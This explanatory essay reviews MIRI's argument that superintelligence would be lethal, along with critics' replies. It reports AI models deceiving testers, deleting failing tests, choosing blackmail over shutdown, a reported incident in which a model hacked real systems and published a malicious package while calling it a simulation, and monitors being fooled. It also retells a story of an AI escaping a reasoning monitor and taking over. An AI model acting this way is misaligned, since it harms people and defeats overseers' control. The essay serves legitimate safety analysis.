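MIRI's staff also pointed to a real AI, the Microsoft chatbot that became known as Sydney. Its erratic behaviour after its release in early 2023 gave the public a glimpse of what companies usually train away. A reader thought there were better examples by August 2025, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which OpenAI had trained and instructed the model to avoid and which the company's own tests had failed to catch. A staff member replied that the worst of the flattery came in April, after MIRI had published the essay. But flattery is a strange example of a goal nobody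 chose. If raters like praise, training on their ratings rewards praise, and the AI is doing what the training rewarded. That makes flattery a failure of outer alignment, which MIRI considers the less fundamental problem.

One reader found a gap between MIRI's evidence and its conclusion. The essay mainly argues that developers can't make a superintelligence pursue the goals they choose, which doesn't show that the goals it acquires will be bad for people. A staff member answered that nobody can prove anything about future systems and that the essay offers arguments, which is true but doesn't fill the gap. MIRI's main argument for filling it, that most possible goals leave no room for humans, comes in the next part of the essay.

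### The first critical try

Yudkowsky had told his TED audience that people would get no second attempt at aligning a superintelligence. MIRI's staff accepted that trial and error works for today's AI, but thought many problems would not appear until an AI was strong enough to overpower people. You can't find out whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. In their view, an AI that wanted to take over would likewise behave well until it had a real chance, which even people who aren't very smart can do.

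Shlegeris chose this passage as an example of one that doesn't work if AI improves slowly. Yudkowsky disagreed. Imagine, he wrote, that you are raising a dragon in your city. However much you learn from the baby dragon, one day the dragon will be able to defeat your army and burn the city down, and what you learned must then turn out to be right the first time. It doesn't help if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day. Nor does it help if there are a hundred dragons, each with an owner who thinks it is loyal. (On teams, at least, Anthropic's researchers have since found something that fits his view. Groups of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective solutions than single agents, but less aligned ones.)

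Shlegeris agreed that some risk always remains when people move from safe tests to a dangerous situation. But he objected that the dragon example doesn't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the lessons would probably fail to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had made a similar complaint. He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued that people can still learn something about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

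Shlegeris asked what exactly would change when AI became strong enough to take over. He distinguished when AIs begin to plot against people from when their plots could succeed, and saw no strong reason for the two points to be close together. Individual humans, for example, are clever enough to plot but generally can't overpower everyone else. If the two points are far apart, researchers will have either weak AIs that plot, which they can study and test fixes on, or strong AIs that can help them and haven't begun to plot.

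Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between the last safe test and the first situation where a failure kills everyone. Twelve of the changes gave some early sign, which alert researchers noticed. The researchers anticipated another six without such signs and tested for those as well. That leaves six changes that nobody expected. Even if two thirds of the researchers' solutions survive those six, the failure of the other third kills everyone. He thought even this scenario was too optimistic about our actual society.

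A reader objected that losing a third of the solutions need not be fatal, because several monitors might watch an AI's reasoning for signs of plotting, and a hostile AI would have to get past all of them. If six safeguards each have two chances in three of working, independently of the others, the chance of safety is about 9 percent when all six must work and about 99.9 percent when any one is enough. Real safeguards will fall somewhere between these cases, and probably won't be independent, because an AI that can deceive one monitor will often be able to deceive a similar one.

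Shlegeris also doubted that two dozen things would change at once, because machine learning doesn't normally produce that many sudden jumps. Yudkowsky replied that AIs would become smarter than any person and then smarter than humanity, that each generation would write the next, and that they would have options they had never had in training. He also said that alignment methods were already failing, since Claude Sonnet was deleting tests its code couldn't pass instead of rewriting the code.

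This kind of cheating is called *reward hacking*. Shlegeris said that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it for years before it became a practical problem, so it was a poor example of an unpleasant surprise. He also thought it had become less common as methods improved, even though the models had become more capable, citing a chart in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models. He would start to expect strange new failures if such failures had appeared with every tenfold increase in effective computing power and researchers couldn't have found them in weaker models, but he didn't think many failures so far were like that.

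Yudkowsky answered that what researchers *could* have found is irrelevant, and that people can die from missing one fact they might have observed. By then the two were partly arguing about different questions. Shlegeris was asking whether careful researchers could cross the gap, given gradual progress, while Yudkowsky was asking whether people will cross it. Shlegeris also said that AI companies would probably be "wildly more reckless" in practice. Someone can agree with him about the technical question and still want a halt.

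Another commenter gave a better example than the dragon of how a test might differ from reality. Crash tests are informative because the cars a carmaker sells are almost exact copies of the cars it crashes. Satellites are harder to test, since nobody can reproduce four years in orbit on the ground, but many still work on the first try. The commenter then imagined a satellite with a switch between "test" and "launch" modes that run quite different software, and a law that lets engineers use only the test software before the launch. The engineers could fix every fault they found and still not know what would happen in orbit. According to the commenter, a superintelligence would be like that satellite, because it would know whether it had a real opportunity to take over. Researchers might try to trick it with a fake opportunity, but the commenter doubted that anyone could make one convincing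 enough.

This is the difference between test and reality that Shlegeris had asked for. He had largely accepted it for AIs that are working against their developers, since such AIs would hide the problems a test should reveal. He wanted good evidence, before AIs became strong enough to take over, that they weren't working against anyone. The main question is therefore whether researchers can tell a hostile AI from a friendly one while it is still weak.

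### What the experiments have found

People who use AI every day may find this hard to believe, because they can close the window and the chatbot doesn't try to stop them. MIRI's staff answered that an AI's resistance may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people, and that the first AIs to deceive their testers will be bad at it. They warned that observers who see a clumsy attempt will conclude too soon that such behaviour is harmless.

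That could well be true, but it lets MIRI count a failed plot as a warning and the absence of plots as a sign that the AI is still too weak. Barnett raised this difficulty in 2024 and repeated the complaint with two colleagues in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). A reader of that essay replied that people shouldn't accept only one kind of evidence. Experiments can't settle what a superintelligence would do, but they can test the separate parts of MIRI's argument, and researchers have now run many of them.

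Bensinger's team gave two examples from 2024. In "Sleeper Agents", a paper that Anthropic published in January, researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training. The AI kept them secret when researchers evaluated it and, according to MIRI, calculated, though badly, when to lie so that the company would release it. In September Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported something similar about OpenAI's o1-preview. The first result shows that a model can hide a goal from its testers, but not that ordinary training produces hidden goals, because the researchers put this one there deliberately.

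In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested models for what they called agentic misalignment. According to the critic's post on diagnostic dilution, they told recent models to focus on their goal above all else, then made them choose between being shut down and committing blackmail or even murder. The models chose the crime reasonably often. The researchers had practically asked the models to be stubborn, so this is weak evidence about what an AI would do without such an instruction. But newer models, which can handle longer tasks, seemed to do it more, and the critic conceded that this gave slight support to the idea that goal-directedness spreads.

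By 2026 researchers also had evidence that alignment training can hold up outside the tests it was designed for. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an automated agent that reduced flattery, political bias and the success of some tricks for getting forbidden answers from a model. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether language models could help to align themselves, which is close to the plan that MIRI calls unsound.

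The most thorough test, reported in August in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and seeking power. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, looked at the score and tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any test questions, and a separate program rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

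The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the improved models did better than the originals in almost every case. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues said, because the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

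These results count against a strong reading of MIRI's claim that training changes only "surface behaviors", since the improvement should then have disappeared on the unseen test. However, when the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which is what MIRI would expect from a model that has learned a proxy. The main experiments used models with between two and seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and models that small are unlikely to be hiding anything on purpose. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that a benchmark can score. They cited other researchers' warning that automated alignment research can be dangerous when people can't tell whether the answer is right, and people usually couldn't tell if the research were about aligning a superintelligence. Greenblatt's plan to hand the work to AIs would need them to succeed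 on those problems.

The evidence on the other side comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that required finding a secret piece of text on a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them.

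Claude Mythos 5 behaved much like the AI with the factory. To publish software on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python programs, it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, registered an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database.

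Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, although it had strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from particular points in the record, with clearer signs that the situation was real. It became more likely to mention that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof that the situation was real. When questioned later, it was also more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

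This is strong evidence for stubbornness and much weaker evidence for goals nobody chose. Every model was trying to solve the exercise people had set. Anthropic found no goal beyond the task, no attempt to hide their actions and no cooperation between copies, and in some cases a model tried to abandon the task. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, although it usually carried on when the researchers repeated the experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. It attacked far less often when the researchers added hints that it had no permission. A system that takes account of permission is the kind Shlegeris hoped to have while AIs are still weak.

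Anthropic then rebuilt parts of these situations, and of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as tests for several models. In the test based on its own exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The researchers also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning that had let Mythos 5 explain away the evidence, even on a test the training hadn't covered.

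But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about drawing conclusions about the real world from the lower figure. The commenter with the satellite had worried about an AI that behaves well because it knows it is in a test. Here the models behaved badly after concluding that they were in one, and Mythos 5 had reached that conclusion wrongly. Either way, behaviour in a test is a poor guide to behaviour outside it. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

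Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the incidents, which bears on whether people can still stop today's models. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that nothing was real misled the monitor too.

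## The essay's third claim: the wrong goals would be lethal, so development must halt

The fourth part of "The Problem" argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would act against people, because it would gain by doing so and would be able to win. The fifth part asks governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Why the goal hardly matters

MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat the world much as the chess program Stockfish treats its opponent's pieces. Stockfish captures them because a player with more pieces usually wins, not out of hostility. An AI trying to prove as many theorems as possible and an AI trying to cover the planet with statues would both need energy and materials, and both would get further if nobody could interfere. Writers on AI use the term *instrumental convergence* for this tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate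 steps, above all gaining resources and control.

People can therefore predict an AI's early moves without knowing its final goal. Bensinger's team thought that guessing the final goal was hopeless, just as nobody watching humans evolve could have foreseen that they would enjoy slapstick comedy or prefer their ice cream frozen.

Even without malice, an AI gathering resources could kill people in several ways. It might use up the air, water and sunlight that keep them alive. It might get rid of them because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might kill them as a side effect. If its factories could build more factories, their waste and heat might make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

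The argument works best for goals that have no natural end, such as proving more theorems. An AI that wants one statue needs only some stone. MIRI's staff wrote that an AI would also want control to make sure it reaches its goal, and an AI with one statue can always guard it a little better. But it might instead decide that the statue is safe enough and stop, and the staff didn't explain why that is unlikely.

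Not knowing what an AI will want doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. Bensinger's team compared that reasoning to saying you have a 50 percent chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. Most of the worlds an AI could aim for have no people in them, so most possible outcomes are bad. This rebuts the 50 percent estimate, but developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They train AIs on human writing and correct them for months, which may favour goals that leave room for people. The lottery comparison is a good argument only for someone who already doubts that training does much to shape an AI's goals.

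### Horses after the car

Some people hope a superintelligence would keep humans alive to trade with. They rely on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone worse at everything.

Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or 100 letters in an hour, and a person can write one program or ten letters. To write ten letters, the AI gives up ten programs, but the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person five programs for ten letters, it ends up with five more programs than if it had written the letters itself, and the person ends the hour with five programs instead of one.

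The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and MIRI replies that an AI might gain more by taking people's resources than from either. A person needs farmland to live, and the AI might use the same land to power computers that write thousands of letters an hour. People didn't go on trading with horses after the car arrived. They turned the surplus horses into glue, and the rest survived only as far as people were fond of them. This is a good reply to the economic argument, which doesn't guarantee that a person's wages would buy enough food anyway.

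### Monkeys, wolves and survivors

In 2024, a reader told Duleba that if people's survival depended on an AI's fondness for them, a tiny amount might be enough. In the LessWrong comments on the essay, a reader asked why an AI would want to destroy humanity, and a defender of MIRI answered with the example of monkeys and apes, whose habitats people never set out to destroy. People had other uses for the land and took nearly all of it before conservation began to slow them.

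A critic pointed out that people spend more than a billionth of the world's resources, roughly $100,000 a year, on helping monkeys. A similar share of an AI's resources might prevent human extinction. The critic guessed there was about a 40 percent chance that an AI would care this much, and thought a takeover would more likely than not leave some people alive.

The defender had already warned that an AI might be less kind than humans. They added that surviving under the control of a stronger species is no comfort, since the wolves of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen to become dogs. The critic's side agreed that losing control of the future would be a catastrophe even if everyone now alive survived. The dispute therefore matters more for whether MIRI's claim is accurate than for the policy it recommends.

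Another reader thought that an AI might find cooperation safer than attack. If it attacked and failed, people might destroy it, whereas a cooperative AI would at worst wait longer for power. A MIRI staff member replied that attacking isn't a risk for an AI that waits until it is almost sure of winning. The reader answered that cooperation might still offer better odds, but couldn't say whether it does.

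### Two hundred years a week

To show that a superintelligence could win, Bensinger's team asked readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who never stop working and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. Each week they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 192 years, which the team rounded to "two hundred years of scientific progress". The team expected such a nation to beat the rest of the world as easily as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

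The team then admitted that thinking faster doesn't speed up everything else. A car that is a hundred times faster won't make a trip to the supermarket a hundred times shorter, because of the traffic and the time spent in the shop. If a research project takes ten years, and the scientists spend one of those years waiting for experiments to finish, then thinking ten thousand times faster cuts the other nine years to about eight hours. The experiments still take a year, so the project is only about ten times faster.

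The team answered that a fast thinker would find ways to test less. Programmers at Google try several designs a day because each trial takes little time and effort. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they plan carefully and run simulations first. Every test would be slow to a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster, so it would plan everything as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. It would also prefer to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than anything built on a human scale.

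One commenter called the claim about two hundred years nonsense, arguing that science moves in jumps. A discovery such as quantum mechanics leads quickly to many others, and then a field may stall because the problems are hard or the tools don't exist. The commenter also argued that geniuses get stuck and make mistakes that other people have to catch. They need equipment such as the Large Hadron Collider, which an AI might not control, and simulations eventually stop matching reality.

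The commenter is right about the sentence, which the team's own supermarket example contradicts. "Two hundred years of thinking" would have been accurate. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a lead that large. An AI that does science only ten times faster gains nine years on everyone else each year, and a military lead of a few decades is already enormous. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon described how people who had never seen a gun could watch a European ship arrive and reasonably think they outnumbered the crew.

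The podcast's host raised the common objection that the cleverest people don't run the world. Bourgon answered that his definition of intelligence includes persuasion. People who are good at mathematics may have little charm, but he saw no reason an AI couldn't be good at mathematics and charming.

MIRI also expects a superintelligence to try several plans at once if necessary, since only one has to succeed. Many of the plans MIRI has in mind involve microbes or machines that copy themselves. Something that doubles every day goes from one copy to more than a billion in a month, so people might not notice it for the first three weeks.

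### Many AIs instead of one

Roko thought the whole picture was wrong. He wrote that markets, bureaucracies, social networks and religions run the modern world, rather than any single powerful agent. He expected the same of a world with advanced AI, where dozens or hundreds of designs, each running as thousands of copies or far more, would form competing firms.

Roko thought that a misaligned AI firm would fail for the same reasons as a cat food company that gave up on cat food and tried to conquer the world. Rivals would take the company's customers, and the police would defeat its coup. Every other AI firm would also want the law to hold. He also thought that inner goals matter less than MIRI supposes, since most people work for money rather than out of a pure desire to do their jobs, and their customers still get what they need.

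Roko therefore considered MIRI's advice harmful. He thought that slowing AI down and putting it under central control would give a few people great power, and that advanced AI would be safest if it spread quickly through the existing economy and its system of property rights.

One commenter thought LessWrong underrates this argument, but disagreed with it for two reasons. Many of the competing firms might run copies of the same few models, and copies of one model may share its goals. For example, two copies of an AI that wants paperclips don't care which of them makes the paperclips. The commenter also doubted that people could supervise AIs far cleverer than themselves, even with help from other AIs.

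Roko replied that everyone would have a "guardian angel" AI, much as people now have lawyers and financial advisers. The commenter asked what would happen if two advisers agreed about everything people could check within three months but disagreed about the next five years. Roko thought advisers would build up reputations. Even if they hated their clients, he said, they could watch one another, and people could reward the first to report a betrayal. He said this would be safe as long as the AIs found it hard to coordinate.

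According to another commenter, Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate easily. Two of them might examine each other's reasoning and confirm that both would keep a bargain, which people can't do. They could then agree to take what humans own and leave each other alone. Roko answered that lawyers and accountants write contracts for a living and could in theory conspire to take everyone's money, but they just charge high fees. A critic said that this would be less reassuring if the lawyers outnumbered everyone else, thought faster and had the stronger army.

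Other commenters thought property rights could be part of the danger. Slave owners treated Africans as property under the law, and no legal system lets a cow own its field. One commenter expected AI firms to dispossess people by legal means such as manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying. Roko agreed that AIs might come to run a system that excludes humans, but thought it would be hard to get there step by step from the present one. He asked why today's system doesn't dispossess pensioners, who no longer work. Others replied that workers expect to grow old themselves and have relatives they love, while AIs would have neither reason to protect people.

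Roko gives a good reason to doubt that a single AI would seize everything while the others did nothing to stop it. He gives much less reason to expect that people would do well in an economy that no longer needed them, and MIRI's horse analogy fits that economy better than it fits a coup. Horses were replaced without any conspiracy, as farmers and carriers each bought a cheaper machine while the courts and the police worked as usual. People, unlike horses, own property, so their prospects would depend on whether AIs still respected that ownership once they no longer needed people.

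### "Upward of 90%"

MIRI wrote in the essay that its research leadership, if it had to put a number on the chance of extinction "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response", would choose one "upward of 90%". This is the judgement of a few people, who showed no calculation. Not everyone at MIRI was that confident. A staff member who had worked on the essay said in the comments that they were "deeply uncertain".

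MIRI's 90 percent figure also applies only if governments don't respond forcefully. If there is a 30 percent chance that they do, and a forceful response cuts the risk to 20 percent, someone who accepts MIRI's figure should put the overall chance of extinction at 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20, or 69 percent.

MIRI's extinction scenario has five conditions: somebody builds a superintelligence, it pursues goals, the goals are wrong, it is able to win, and it leaves nobody alive. For all five to have a combined probability of 90 percent, each must be about 98 percent likely, given the ones before it.

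A reader who had preordered the book objected that this was too aggressive for a short essay, and that MIRI's staff had dismissed *alignment by default*, the hope that AIs will turn out well without any special breakthrough, without arguing against it. Another reader replied that people who believe the figure is 90 percent would be dishonest to give a lower one, and that hardly anyone would learn of their belief if they stated it only when they had room for a whole book. A staff member pointed out the condition, which the first reader admitted to having missed. The staff member added that the essay was itself the argument against alignment by default, because people who expect it usually disagree with one of the essay's earlier steps.

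MIRI's leaders do seem to believe the number, but the complaint is still fair because the essay can't make a neutral reader 98 percent confident in every step. One critic gave about a 35 percent chance that people could safely hand the alignment work to AIs, and thought the overall outcome was closer to a coin toss. MIRI's own staff quoted Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's disbanded alignment team and had put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent.

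The "deeply uncertain" staff member gave a reason for a halt that doesn't depend on the 90 percent figure. They were confident only that superintelligence would be fatal if it arrived in the next few years. They wanted a moratorium because it would help in more possible futures than any other plan, whereas someone who knew exactly what would go wrong could ask for a narrower remedy. This is a better argument for caution than the 90 percent figure, though it leaves out the downsides of a moratorium.

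### The off-switch and the halt

MIRI asked for a worldwide ban in the Briefing because it thinks a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On this view, Americans would be in just as much danger if laboratories in the United States and a few allied countries stopped while one elsewhere carried on, and building a superintelligence first would not protect them either.

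MIRI's conclusion that development must halt holds only if even a careful project would probably fail at alignment. Someone who thinks a careful American project has a fair chance of success, and a careless rival a much smaller one, has a reason to want the careful project to win the race.

The halt would last at least until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. To prepare the off-switch, governments would need the monitoring that the Briefing describes, and they would also have to settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how others carry it out.

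One commenter, who studied interpretability, thought people could already stop any AI by closing the program. A staff member replied that nobody has arrangements for doing this on a large scale. Governments would need to be able to cut power to a data centre without causing a disaster, and to know that the AI hadn't already copied itself elsewhere.

Bensinger's team hoped that an off-switch would win more support than a halt because it would also help in smaller emergencies. For example, bots might flood the internet with false advice during an epidemic, or AIs might get stuck replying to one another and slow the network. Without preparation, officials would argue about who was in charge while companies went to court. The team also thought governments should act before essential services came to depend on AI, because turning it off would then be much more expensive.

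### What a halt might cost

The reviewer who had compared AI training to dog training called the off-switch the most urgent task for policy, but rejected a long halt. "A halt is both expensive and risky," the reviewer wrote, warning that developers might carry on secretly without any safety rules. Once legal work resumed, the reviewer added, it might go faster and less carefully than if cautious progress had continued.

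The reviewer wanted governments to prepare to slow or stop some kinds of AI for several years, mainly systems that act on their own, but not tool-like ones. Companies would also regularly ask their best AIs how dangerous the next one would be. This would cost almost nothing, though a company would have to decide how much to trust the answers. The reviewer expected the industry to fight MIRI's proposed halt much harder than this plan, and after working through the costs was no longer sure whether to count MIRI as an ally.

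A halt that covered only training would risk a sudden jump in progress when it ended. If chips kept improving during a ten-year ban on large training runs, the first laboratory to start again could make ten years of progress almost at once. MIRI's later proposal would also restrict some research on chips and algorithms.

People also disagree about how long a halt should last. One commenter thought a thousand years of research would be reasonable if it secured humanity's whole future. Another replied that a ten-year pause might be the better request, even if a thousand years would be ideal, because it was far more achievable. Barnett had already argued in 2024 that any delay loses lives that advanced medicine might have saved.

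### Four scenarios

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could control AI, went into the details that the essay left out. In May 2025 it published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that sorts the open questions into four scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the off-switch together and later use it to stop frontier development.
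- **US National Project.** The American government runs its own project and tries to stay ahead. The team asked how anyone would measure the lead, how the project would end, and how the government could change course.
- **Light-Touch.** Governments mostly leave companies alone, and dangerous abilities spread.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries discourage one another from racing ahead by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. In April 2025, MIRI had published a post on what would have to change before such threats could work as a deterrent.

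MIRI favoured the first, but the other three are useful because governments may choose them anyway. The team could then study how to move from a national project or a light-touch policy to something safer.

### A sample treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China and open to other countries. Members would stop large-scale training and the research that leads towards superintelligence, but people would keep today's safe AI applications. Because the members don't trust one another, they would verify compliance.

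MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these main limits. An "operation" is one arithmetic step by a computer, and the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²² operations | The developer reports it, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
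| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power | The owner moves them to a monitored site |

GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ operations, and about 30 had done so by 2025. The ban would begin at about a tenth of that size, though an international body could approve exceptions for narrow purposes such as medicine. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect a well-funded university laboratory but hardly any households.

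The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ operations even if they ran perfectly. But they could pass 10²² in about a week. At that scale, inspectors would depend on honest reports, informers and intelligence agencies.

In 2024 a reader warned Duleba that a ban on large training runs would not cover better algorithms. In December 2025 MIRI's team published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10²³ a year from now, well under the ban's threshold. The draft treaty would therefore let the international body lower the thresholds, and would have members restrict research on more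 efficient training, faster chips and ways of training across scattered computers.

The research rules are probably the hardest part to accept, because governments would control what scientists may study and share. The draft cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. It would still allow work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

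The draft treaty also turned the idea behind Yudkowsky's 2023 sentence about airstrikes into a procedure. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, refuse visas or go to the UN Security Council. They could attack the site with cyberweapons or military force only in an emergency or when everything else had failed. They would have to limit the harm to others, explain their actions publicly and stop when the project stopped. MIRI argued that frightened countries might attack such projects even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give them alternatives.

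It is less clear what would happen if the United States or China cheated. The two countries would make up the council that approves short-notice inspections, and it would decide unanimously, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The drafters' safeguard is that both countries would also spy on each other, as they did with nuclear weapons. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and let the others make sure it couldn't go on to build superintelligence.

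*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, borrows heavily from arms control. Its notes describe how the nuclear arrangements came in separate treaties over 35 years, from the founding of the inspection agency in 1956 to the START treaty in 1991. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that these precedents answer people who think regulating AI is unimaginable, but that they don't make it normal or easy. He also said that inspectors might find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

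In the LessWrong discussion of *An International Agreement*, critics complained that the plan included no way to end the pause, and that a fast takeoff after thirty years might be worse than a gradual one now. A defender answered that governments able to enforce the pause could also choose a slow restart, and that the treaty's governing body could change the rules when it was ready. This answer leaves open what evidence should persuade them to end the halt.

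MIRI didn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. The United States and China might first promise not to use AI to attack each other's essential services, and start tracking their own chips. They could then set up direct lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs. After testing ways to check compliance, they would agree on binding limits and invite other countries to join. MIRI has collected statements since 2017 by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to discuss global rules for AI. MIRI's plan starts from that willingness, which falls far short of agreeing to foreign inspectors.

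When the report appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still thought the plan would be technically enough if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that advances in AI could weaken it, and that the political will did not yet exist. Much of the team's work that year was on how someone might cheat. In April, MIRI examined whether developers could secretly train a model on computers in many places during a pause. In July, it published a project on limiting the speed of connections between chips so that inspectors could verify that nobody was using them for training. An August post described a method for predicting which alarming events would move governments to act.

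## The book and its online supplement, September 2025, and what reviewers said

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on 16 September 2025, less than sixteen months after Duleba wrote that her team was exploring a short book for general readers. She had also wanted an online reference for the complications the book would leave out, and MIRI's staff produced one to accompany the book. Newcomers could now learn MIRI's case from three long texts.

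| | Essay | Book | Online supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 7,000 words | About 250 pages, or six hours as an audiobook | About 200,000 words, by MIRI's estimate in 2025 |
| Price | Free | £22 for the British hardback | Free |
| Form | One argument in five claims | Parables and arguments, then a story, then a plan | Questions and answers for each chapter |

### Parables and footnotes

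The book makes much the same case as the essay, but mostly through stories. In one, gods compete with the species they have made. The ape-god says it has nearly won, and the others can't see how, since its creatures have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god doubts that any animal could reach the Moon without growing organs that make rocket fuel. The essay makes the same point using facts about transistors and neurons, which are easier to check but harder to remember.

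Another story is about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep people chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and locks people in cages, where they must chat with it and sound delighted. In Yudkowsky and Soares's more complicated versions, Mink might instead prefer artificial partners, angry partners, or nonsense text that triggers its sense of a good chat more strongly than any conversation does. The story illustrates the essay's claim that training produces "unpredictable proxies" and is meant to make readers feel how far a proxy might drift.

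In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell visitors not to read the supplement from end to end. The book is meant to contain the whole core argument, and the website is for anyone with a particular question or objection. Each chapter of the book ends with a QR code that opens the matching page. The codes address a weakness in Duleba's plan, which depended on doubtful readers looking up the reference. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Howe, Bensinger and the rest of the communications team assembled the site, and that MIRI's governance researchers helped with its draft treaty.

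Each page begins with a list of questions it skips because the book covers them. *Resources for Chapter 1*, for example, skips the question of whether machines can become smarter than people. *Resources for Chapter 12* discusses whether we must accept some risk, given that nobody will ever prove a superintelligence safe.

### "Why not just unplug it?"

Many people's first thought about a dangerous AI is that someone could switch it off. In the essay, MIRI mainly explained why an AI would treat a shutdown as an obstacle to its goal, but a sceptic will also want to know what a program in a data centre could do to prevent one.

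Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the story that fills the middle of the book, which Scott Alexander (2025) retells in detail in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company runs its new AI, Sable, on all the company's processors for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve some hard mathematical problems. A smaller AI monitors Sable's reasoning for forbidden thoughts, such as plans for self-improvement. Sable's reasoning drifts into an idiom the monitor doesn't recognise, and Sable decides to escape while reasoning in that idiom.

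Sable can't just leave, because the company plans to release only a weaker version. So Sable arranges for that version to acquire its wish to escape during training. After the release, copies of the weaker AI find each other, steal the full Sable from the company and run it on computers they rent with stolen cryptocurrency, so unplugging the company's machines would no longer help.

Sable then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. The virus keeps mutating, and people give Sable more and more computers to find new cures, so they cannot unplug it without abandoning the sick. Once Sable can keep its own machines running, it either kills everyone directly or expands its industry until the waste heat kills them.

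The difficulty has therefore changed from the essay, where the AI would not want people to unplug it, to the book, where nobody knows which machines to unplug and, later, nobody dares to. Alexander thought the book's scenario was needlessly elaborate. He remembered people in 2005 insisting that nobody would be stupid enough to connect such an AI to the internet, and he thought the only reasonable answer now was "lol", since investors would compete to build it factories. His version is more convincing than the virus because it needs no crime, only the growing dependence on AI that Bensinger's team had already warned about in the essay.

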